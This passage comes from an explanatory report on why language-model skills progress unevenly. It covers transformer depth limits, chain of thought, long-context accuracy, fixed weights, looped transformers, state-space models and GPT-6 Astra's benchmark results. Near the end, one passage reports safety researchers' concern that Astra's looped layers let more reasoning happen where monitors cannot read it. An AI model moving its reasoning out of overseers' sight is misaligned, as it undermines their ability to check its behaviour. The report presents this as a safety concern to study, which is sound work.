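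Programming is both checkable and lucrative, so its rapid progress can't show which matters more. Differences within programming are more informative, because companies want software that is well designed as well as correct. Tests are much better at checking whether code works than whether it is well designed, and METR's maintainers accepted far fewer patches than passed the tests. Karpathy likewise finds that models write code that works but is bloated and awkward, and that they failed when he asked them to simplify a small program as far as possible. He suspects that "there may be no aesthetics reward, or it is not good enough".

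Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle to models developing better taste, and suggests that a council of language-model judges could make even writing verifiable to some extent. The judges would need to make different mistakes from one another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, made the same errors so often that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

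## Which limits does the transformer itself impose?

The best-established limit of the transformer is the number of steps it can work through before writing each token. A model can largely get around this limit by reasoning in writing. Three other features of current language models may also hold some skills back: they write from left to right, they have to pick out what matters from very long texts, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. Each feature is consistent with some known failures, but better training, notes or tools can reduce many of those failures without a new network design.

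### Hard puzzles and easy ones

Training data can cause weaknesses that look architectural. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model learned from a million solutions to random boards, each written as 16 symbols for the starting board and one for each move. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards.

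But when Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed the same way on a solved board. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Every game the model won passed through a board one move from the solution, so the model could make the right last move at the end of a long game. It failed only when such a board came at the start. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data contained hardly any. Bhatia blames the data for the failure, and the model's success at the end of long games supports that explanation.

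The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* describes a similar case, in which a two-layer transformer failed completely at multiplying long numbers after standard training. When researchers added a training signal that taught it to keep track of running sums, its accuracy rose to 99%, so two layers were enough for the task.

### A fixed number of layers

When a model has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Each layer works on every position at the same time, so a longer text gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes earlier proofs that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that simple voting units can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however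 long the input is. Each unit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of units can grow only polynomially with the input's length, for example as its square or cube.

Counting and adding are in this class, but following a series of swaps probably isn't. Suppose five people start in five numbered rooms and trade places in pairs:

| Event | Ann | Ben | Cho | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
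| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Dev swap | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ann and Eve swap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben and Cho swap | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The order of the swaps matters. If the first two happened the other way round, Cho, Dev and Eve would all end up in different rooms. Counting how often each person moved is therefore not enough to work out where everyone ends up.

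A network can save time by combining the swaps in pairs. While one part merges the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, another part merges the next two, and the following round merges the results. This takes two rounds for four swaps, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers has too few for a long enough list of swaps. Most computer scientists believe that no shortcut avoids this, though nobody has proved it.

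The limit can be a long way off. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can follow n events of this kind if it has

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 events and 80 layers for about 262,000. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. To check this, the two researchers trained small transformers to track rearrangements of five items. Doubling the length that a network could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the formula. Width helped far less. Making a six-layer network twice as wide let it follow only about seven more events.

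Chain of thought gives the model more steps. It can write down who is in which room after every swap, a format that *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses to train models on this task. Each new line then requires only one swap. How much a chain adds depends on how fast it grows with the length of the input, n:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can do with it |
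|---|---|
| No chain | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Follow any series of swaps, or simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Proportional to n² | Find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

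The second row comes from the 2025 paper and the others from the 2023 one. For 1,000 swaps, log₂ n is about 10, and ten tokens are far too few to record them. The proofs simplify how attention works, and most of the limits depend on unproved conjectures like the one about swaps. But according to the 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain inside TC⁰, while a chain of unlimited length lets them carry out any computation.

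Current models depend on written reasoning for this kind of task, but without it they fail on much shorter inputs than the theory requires. Jeonghoon Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to combine two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 cases right, usually because it gave the latest rearrangement as the answer. When it reasoned first, it got 96 of 100 right, and it made no mistakes in further tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements. Nine layers are enough for two rearrangements by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the low score without visible reasoning. Lee also warns that the theorem doesn't establish the cause of errors on short inputs.

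Lee then gave ten models five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning, while four other models solved none. Sonnet typically used about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. Its reasoning therefore grew roughly in proportion to the task, as the theory suggests. One of the four that failed, Nemotron-3-Ultra, used up its output limit of 32,768 tokens on every document before answering.

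A network can also carry information forward without writing it out, by feeding its internal state back into itself. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer network that did this learned to track rearrangements at every length in its training range.

The fixed number of layers should matter most when a model has to follow many changes without writing them down, such as amendments to a contract or updates to a variable in a program. Transformers can often avoid this problem because, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains, they can search their whole input for the answer instead of tracking each change. If a story mentions every place where Ann puts her key, the latest mention is enough to find it. But if the story says "Ann and Ben swapped rooms," looking up the last mention of Ann doesn't help find her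 room, because the sentence names neither room.

This makes the number of layers a weak explanation for poor writing or poor software design, because a model can plan for thousands of tokens before it starts. However, models don't usually stop to reason between the sentences of the final text. Before each sentence, a writer has to check whether the reader has already met every idea in it. Unless the model has planned for this, it has to make that check in very few steps.

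### Writing from left to right

A model can't delete a token it has written, so a poor early choice may constrain everything that follows. If an explanation opens with "there are two causes" and a third comes up later, a human writer would go back and change the opening, but the model has to leave out the third cause or contradict itself. This limit should hurt long explanations most, because their order depends on material that comes later.

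There is also a mathematical argument that errors must accumulate, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun made well known in 2023. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p and can never repair a mistake. The number of steps H that it can complete without error, with a probability of s, is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

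Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the task length from 69 steps to 693, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a benchmark of single steps. Progress on long tasks can therefore be fast while progress on short ones seems to be slowing.

They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, far more than a constant accuracy of 99% would predict.

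Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to a total that was already wrong. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, but got worse when it contained errors, so the length of the text was not their main problem. Pretraining may be the cause, because it teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

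Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. They stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason, deleting the old turns also helped, while asking them to check their own answers helped only partly. In a single-turn version of the task, the largest models without reasoning couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues conclude that their results describe current models, not an inherent property of transformers.

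Models can revise their work, which is the best reply to the argument about accumulating errors. If a model with 99% accuracy per step finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its error rate falls to 0.1%, and it can complete ten times as many steps, on average, before an error remains. The Riemann proof is an extreme example. If Claude had written its 17 million lines in one pass, with an average of one error per million lines, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. When the checker rejects a faulty step, the model tries again, so a mistake slows the work but doesn't ruin the result.

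Without an outside check, strong models still fail on long chains of deduction. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 maintained high accuracy up to 16 levels of reasoning and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between levels 14 and 16 and was close to that of random guessing by level 22. The deeper problems were also longer, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of depth and length, though the problems were well within the models' input limits.

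Essays have no proof checker, so the model has to detect faults itself. The model in Mollick's experiment could rewrite every page of its literature course but failed to detect that the course was dull, so left-to-right writing was not what stopped it from improving the course. Nor does left-to-right writing stop coding agents from fixing their mistakes, since they can edit any line of a program. It remains a more plausible obstacle when a model has to produce a long text in one pass.

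### Finding what matters in a long text

Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is several long novels, but a model may not use all of the text equally well. Since attention weights add up to one, a relevant token has more competition in a longer text. Suppose its relevance score is g points above the scores of all the others, which are equal. In a text of n tokens, its share of the attention is

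e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 10, the token gets 73% of the attention in a text of 8,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million. Getting back to 73% would require a g of nearly 15. Training can teach a network to make such sharp distinctions, and a network has many attention units that respond to different things. The formula therefore describes a difficulty that grows with length rather than a fixed barrier. This difficulty should hurt skills that depend on scattered details, such as writing a report from many sources, changing a large program or following a rule given 200 pages earlier.

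Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, measured how the scores of 26 models decline as texts lengthen from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's overall score for lengths up to a million tokens was 24.3% lower than its score for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%.

The decline also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving specific passages fell from 88 to 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85 to 50. But both models scored about 98, even with the longest texts included, when they classified new cases from a long series of labelled examples. Many models also lost less on questions about code than on retrieval. Some of the largest losses overstate the problem, because the test cut out the middle of any text too long for a model to accept.

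Newer models still lose accuracy on longer inputs. In one test, a model has to search through a large network of links. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, according to Agentpedia, a website that summarized Anthropic's results.

A model's accuracy depends on where the evidence is in a text, as well as on the text's length. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared two ordinary language models with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options. All three used evidence least well when it was near the middle of the text. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, so accuracy can drop long before a text reaches the maximum length. The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks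 Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on simple questions about texts of 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed on harder questions about texts of the same length.

The architecture may well contribute, since all of these models have some trouble with long texts. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 and GLM-4.7 differ so much despite their broadly similar designs. In ATLAS, 11 of the 15 reasoning models lost less than 25%, while the non-reasoning models lost about 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, because the two groups also differ in training data and methods.

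Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the text short. In compaction, the software around a model has it summarize the earlier part of a long session, then replaces that part with the summary. Claude's consumer apps do this automatically. But the model has to choose what to keep before it's clear which details will be needed later. A summary of a design discussion may record which database the team chose but omit the reason, which matters if somebody proposes a change a week later.

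External notes work better when the information has a clear structure. Lee had seven models read the room-swap documents 50 lines at a time and list only who swapped with whom. A small program then tracked the rooms. All seven models solved every document, including the four that had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could already do the task, the typical time fell from 136 seconds to 10 and the average cost from 33 cents to 15.

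However, an exact record also preserves mistakes. In another of Lee's tests, a small model misread event 278 in a series of 43,687, and the record was wrong from there to the end. Leaving events out is worse than misreading one, and when an early version skipped those it was unsure of, the share of correct final results fell from 80.2% to 1.5% or less. Ordinary writing is also much harder to turn into a record than a list of swaps is. On 500 free-form comments from software projects, a model Lee trained for the purpose identified the right value in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for guesses based on how common each value was.

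### Weights that stay fixed in use

Training changes a model's weights, but using the model normally doesn't. Whatever the model learns in a session is in the text it can see, and the next session starts from the same weights. Even after hundreds of sessions, a model therefore lacks what an employee would learn in six months, such as which colleague dislikes jargon or which part of the software breaks easily, unless someone has written it down for the model.

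The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that language models' inability to improve with practice is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better as they work. He compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of children. Each child plays until the first mistake and then leaves. The teacher writes instructions for the next child, who has never touched a saxophone, but no instructions would be good enough to teach that child to play.

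Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument on Patel's podcast later that year, saying that models generalize far worse than people, who can learn a new skill from little practice. He described the goal as a system that can learn any job, like a very bright and eager teenager, rather than one that already knows how to do every job when it is released. Sinha and colleagues' experiment on running totals gives a small example of this difference, because the models without reasoning got worse as they repeated the task, while people tend to improve with repetition.

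Two replies to Patel answer him only partly. The first is that models already learn a good deal from the text in front of them. The ATLAS scores of about 98 for following labelled examples suggest that the best models can pick up a pattern and apply it over very long inputs, but sorting examples into categories is much simpler than learning a job. The second is that models can write notes for themselves. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Anthropic built Fable 5 to improve its own work with notes it keeps as it goes along, though Vellum is a software vendor repeating a developer's description. Patel's saxophone example, however, is about skills that people can't put into notes.

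Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment on literary style offers some evidence that he is right about the difference. Expert readers liked the model's writing after fine-tuning, but not when the model was only given instructions and examples in the prompt. Changing the weights therefore taught the model something that the prompt had not, though the fine-tuning also used far more text.

The same experiment shows that the transformer itself doesn't require fixed weights. A developer could keep training a model while people use it, with the same kind of algorithm that first trained it, but there are practical reasons not to. A separate version for each customer would cost more to store and run, while a shared version might reveal one customer's secrets to another. The developer would also have to keep repeating its safety tests, because further training might change the model's behavior.

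Keeping the weights fixed is therefore mainly a deployment choice, but updating them wouldn't be enough for a model to learn as well as a good employee does. Current training methods usually need many examples or many attempts with a clear reward, whereas an employee can learn from a single remark. New training can also damage old skills. Huan and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on mathematics became much worse at following instructions. These are problems with the learning algorithm, and a different network design might help, but nothing in the attention or feed-forward layers prevents a transformer from learning on the job.

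### Links to explanation, design and instruction-following

The table rates the evidence linking each feature to each of the three skills. "Shown" means researchers worked around the feature in an experiment and the skill improved. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits known failures, but no experiment has isolated it. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the link, or the evidence points to another cause. Better training may be able to remove even a link marked "shown".

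| Feature | Long-form explanation | Software design | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | Unsupported: models can plan at length before they write | Plausible: predicting how a program's state will change takes many steps | Unsupported: extra reasoning often made models less obedient |
| Left-to-right writing | Plausible: the opening depends on material that comes later | Unsupported: agents can edit any line they have written | Plausible: correcting a draft helped a little, but so did choosing the best of five attempts |
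| Attention over long texts | Plausible: models get worse at finding details in long sources | Plausible: large programs are long texts, though scores on code fell less | Shown, in one model: repeating the constraints after the reasoning raised compliance |
| Weights fixed in use | Plausible: fine-tuning improved literary style where prompts had failed | Plausible: an agent can't absorb a project's unwritten standards over time | Unsupported: the instructions are already in the text |

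## Does changing the architecture change which skills improve?

Changing a model's architecture can help some skills more than others, at least in small models. A transformer that runs the same layers several times tends to be worse at recalling facts than an ordinary one of equal depth, but to match or even beat it on reasoning. The evidence for the loss in recall is stronger than for the gain in reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design, but comparing it with OpenAI's other models can't isolate the effect of the architecture, because OpenAI changed other things too.

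### How recurrent depth works

A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some or all of its layers several times before producing a token. Each loop applies the same parameters to the previous loop's result, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors. A core of four layers combines those vectors with a state, which starts out as random numbers, and produces an updated state. The core then runs again on the new state and the original vectors, so the text stays available in every loop. After the last loop, two closing layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With r loops, the number of layers that a token passes through is

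2 + 4r + 2

With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers, although the network contains only eight. The four core layers hold about 1.5 billion parameters, the opening and closing layers another 1.5 billion, and the table of token vectors 0.5 billion. If all 132 layers had their own parameters, the network would need 32 × 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 50 billion. The looped model therefore takes up far less memory than a 50-billion-parameter model but does about as much calculation for each token.

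Looped models are hard to compare with ordinary ones. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters is shallower and does less calculation, so a looped model may beat it only because of the extra calculation. An ordinary model of the same depth does the same amount of calculation but has many more parameters to store what it learns.

### Reasoning and stored facts

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens from the same collection of text. The table compares the largest model, which had 24 separate layers and a billion parameters, with a 12-layer model and a model that ran its 12 layers twice. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

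| Kind of task | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning puzzles | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

In this experiment, the new architecture made the model more uneven. The looped model did as much calculation as the 24-layer one, but scored 5.0 points higher on word problems and 1.9 points lower on facts. This widened the gap between the two skills from 18.1 points to 25.0.

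To compare kinds of task, Saunshi and colleagues calculate how much of the deeper model's advantage looping recovers:

share recovered = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

For facts, this is (9.3 − 8.2) / (11.2 − 8.2), or 37%. For word problems, the reported figure is 282%, which is so high partly because the deep model was only 2.6 points ahead of the shallow one. The result for word problems also depended on how the layers were looped. Models with eight, six or four layers, looped to the same depth of 24, scored between 24.8% and 29.8%, no clear improvement on the ordinary model's 29.3%. A model that looped only its middle layers scored 28.3%, though it remembered facts almost as well as the 24-layer model. Results on the puzzles were more consistent, with every looped version beating the ordinary model.

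These gains can't come from computing something that the ordinary network couldn't, because running 12 layers twice is the same as running 24 layers in which the last 12 are copies of the first 12. The ordinary network could have learned those copies, but training led it to a different solution.

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether training could lead an ordinary model to a solution like the looped model's. They kept 24 separate layers but added a term to the training objective that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The model's score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems, from 47.5% to 57.2% on puzzles, and from 11.2% to 12.5% on facts. The layers ended up nearly identical, so the model was close to a looped one in practice. But it still had 24 separate layers, so the ordinary model's lower reasoning score was not a limit of its architecture.

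In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance tried to separate a model's knowledge of facts from its ability to use them. They trained small models on invented biographies listing each person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer, then calculated how much of this information the models had memorized. Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, and models without loops both stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters could hold about 350 megabytes of facts, however many times its layers ran. This is a rough extrapolation, because the models tested had at most 40 million parameters.

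In another experiment, models had to work out nested calculations without writing down any steps. On problems with up to 24 operations, a model with 12 separate layers got 34.8% right, while a model with three layers looped four times got 92.2%. A model with six layers looped twice got only 35.1%, although each model applied 12 layers in total. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that combine several facts, such as who taught a person's instructor.

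ByteDance used the design in a family of models called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters and runs its 24 layers four times, for a depth of 96. It did better than the ordinary Qwen3-4B on the MATH500 competition problems (82.4% to 59.6%) but worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.4% to 73.2%). This fits the small experiments, but the two models had different training data, and ByteDance's included a lot of mathematics, so we can't tell from these scores how much looping contributed.

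Looping also made later training harder. Zhu and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning on Ouro, and neither improved it significantly. One difficulty was that standard software for generating answers quickly is built for models that use the same number of steps for every token, whereas Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens. Scores didn't improve even with the number of loops fixed at four, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain after fine-tuning. An architecture can therefore affect a skill indirectly, by making it harder to train the model on that skill.

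### Matching the cost of training

The strictest comparison gives weaker support to the idea that looping helps reasoning. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models on the same stream of text. Some ran a block of layers two, four or eight times, while others had no loops. Each token passed through 20 layers in all of them, and the researchers compared models that had used the same total computation. They then estimated how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth:

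effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in layers that loop, and r is the number of loops. The measured value of φ was 0.46, where 1 would mean that running a layer again is as good as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that the extra loops are useless.

An ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters has 50 million per layer. A looped model of the same depth can have four layers that run once and four that run four times, which gives it about 400 million parameters, half of them in the loop. Since 4^0.46 is 1.89, it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 200 million + 1.89 × 200 million, or about 580 million, parameters, but it takes as much compute to train as the billion-parameter model.

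At every training budget, the ordinary models were best at recalling facts. On questions about a supplied text, models with two or four loops did about as well as the ordinary models. On mathematical word problems and reasoning puzzles, the differences between designs were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same design. Schwethelm and colleagues consider the effect on reasoning unresolved.

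The models in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment may have been too small to show a difference. Saunshi and colleagues' 24-layer model took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is 70 times as many as the largest training run in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment. Schwethelm and colleagues also suggest that differences might become measurable if the training text contained more reasoning. Alternatively, chance may have exaggerated the earlier gains.

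How much a loop helps also depends on how the model is trained. To save computation, developers often adjust the parameters using only the last few loops. In the same experiments, this shortcut allowed training on more text and improved predictions overall, but φ fell to 0.38, probably because the early loops received too little training signal. Better connections between loops raised φ to 0.65. Geiping and colleagues used a version of the shortcut, so their results may understate what recurrent depth can do.

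### Adding loops after training

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so they could change it afterwards without retraining the model. The model solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, with one loop and 34.8% of them with 32 loops. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since the model had relied on repeated loops throughout training.

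A better control is a model trained the same way on the same data, but with only one pass through the core. After training on 180 billion tokens, the control scored 1.8% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 9.0%. The looped model also led by 80.6% to 73.2% on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of science facts, and by 29.2% to 27.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions. Geiping and colleagues say that recurrence helped most on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge, but in percentage points the gain on SciQ was more than three times the gain on ARC-Challenge. The looped model put each token through about 132 layers on average, compared with eight for the control, so the extra computation could account for all these gains.

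The number of useful loops depended on the information in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 when it contained one, and after 32 when it contained 25 or more. Extra loops were also useful outside mathematics. When the model could stop as soon as its prediction settled, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions.

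The looped model's score on a set of elementary science questions also rose, from 38.2% to 49.2%, when the prompt included a relevant fact. Geiping and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reason but has memorized too little. However, some ordinary models in the same comparison gained even more, so the improvement isn't specific to looping.

More loops can also make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with four loops and then tested it with up to eight. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 76.4% with four loops but only 39.3% with eight. The base version's MMLU score fell only from 74.6% to 72.2%. Yet Ouro's responses to harmful requests became safer as the number of loops increased, even beyond four.

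### State-space models and exact copying

State-space models have a different weakness. They replace attention with a running summary of the text, which they update after each token. In its simplest form, the update is

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

Here x_t is the vector for the new token and h_t is the state, a fixed-length list of numbers. The matrices A and B determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas attention compares it with every earlier token.

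However, a state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. A state of b bits can take 2^b values. There are 26ⁿ possible strings of n random letters, so storing one exactly takes n × log₂ 26 bits, or about 4.7 bits per letter. A state of a million bits is full after roughly 213,000 letters. Beyond that length, at least two different strings must produce the same state, and the model can't copy both correctly. Real models may fail on much shorter strings, because they have to learn to use the state efficiently.

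A transformer keeps a separate record of each token and can look it up again. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings, while models with a fixed-size state can't. In their experiments, existing transformers were also much better than fixed-state models at copying and at retrieving information from a text. The architecture clearly limits the skill here, because training can't make a state hold more information than it has room for. This limit could also matter in ordinary work, such as reproducing a contract clause or a variable name exactly.

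Hybrid models combine the two designs so that they can look up exact details but use less computation for most of their processing. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses attention in only 8% of its layers, compared with 15% in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and 25% in Kimi Linear. The paper's seven-billion-parameter model, also called Olmo Hybrid, performed about as well on a range of benchmarks as the slightly larger Nemotron-H, which had trained on 2.5 times as much text.

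These results show that hybrids can be competitive on general tests, but not how much of the transformer's copying ability they have recovered. The hybrids differ in their training data, and an average over many benchmarks could hide a weakness at reproducing long passages. Still, developers can combine attention with a fixed-size memory instead of choosing one or the other.

### What is known about Astra's design

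Astra is the most prominent model that reportedly uses recurrent depth. The technology publication The Information first reported this in September 2026, shortly before the model's release. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI uses the technique for part of the network. Safety researchers worried that more of the model's reasoning would happen where nobody could read it. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible.

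Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in a vendor's blog post, *What Is a Looped Transformer?* Depth here means the longest chain of operations the network performs for one token, so Astra's should be at most about twice as long as GPT-4's. That is a small increase compared with the thousands of extra steps a written chain of thought can provide.

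The statement doesn't give the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (a made-up figure), the limit would be 240. A 60-layer network could reach that by running every layer four times, or by running 20 layers ten times and the other 40 once. The online post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three to four loops, but that estimate depends on how many layers the network has and how many of them repeat.

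In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calls Astra probably the best model he has used, but he is skeptical of the claim that looping hides a model's reasoning. He explains in another article that repeated layers add computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. A looped model may therefore need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger model without loops.

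### Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra's most striking gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 abstract environments. They come without instructions, so a model has to experiment to discover the rules. Sol scored 7.8%, according to Raschka. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with a different one.

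The second harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so Astra can reuse what it has already worked out about an environment. Both runs used the same model, so the architecture can't explain the 37-point difference. A higher effort setting can't explain it either, because the more successful run used a lower one. That run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

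Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% is therefore misleading unless both models had the same help. If Sol's score came from the standard harness, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That would still be a gain of 55 points, far more than Astra gained on most other tests.

In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models have the same overall score of 61 on the firm's general index. The equal totals hide gains and losses on individual tests:

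| Test | Change from Sol to Astra |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | Up 6 points |
| AA-Omniscience (accuracy on factual questions) | Up 4 points |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Up about 80 rating points |
| GDPval-AA v2 (tasks from 44 occupations) | Down about 80 rating points |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | Down 2–3 points |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Down 2–3 points |
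| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | Down 2–3 points |

Astra's hallucination rate also fell from 92% to 51%. Within AA-Briefcase, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

The small experiments suggest that looping alone would produce a different pattern. Looping hurt the recall of facts in those experiments, but Astra's factual accuracy rose. Astra also got slightly worse at scientific programming, which should benefit from better reasoning. Looping could still have had an effect, since Astra may also have more parameters or better data. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's. The network may be more expensive to run, but the price could equally be a commercial decision.

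Token counts are just as hard to interpret. At maximum effort, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, but only about 10% fewer on the general index. If loops were simply replacing written reasoning, the two reductions might have been more similar. The larger reduction in coding could come from training Astra to work efficiently as a coding agent.

There is more direct evidence that OpenAI trained the two models differently. Raschka finds that Astra compares best with other models at graphics and computer use. He links its skill at computer use to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Apple computers for reinforcement learning. According to EconoTimes, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Extensive training on computer use could produce such a gain with either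 architecture. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, rather than the architecture, for Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It is also unclear whether training or architecture explains why Astra's ECI is higher in mathematics than in software.

### How to isolate the effect of looping

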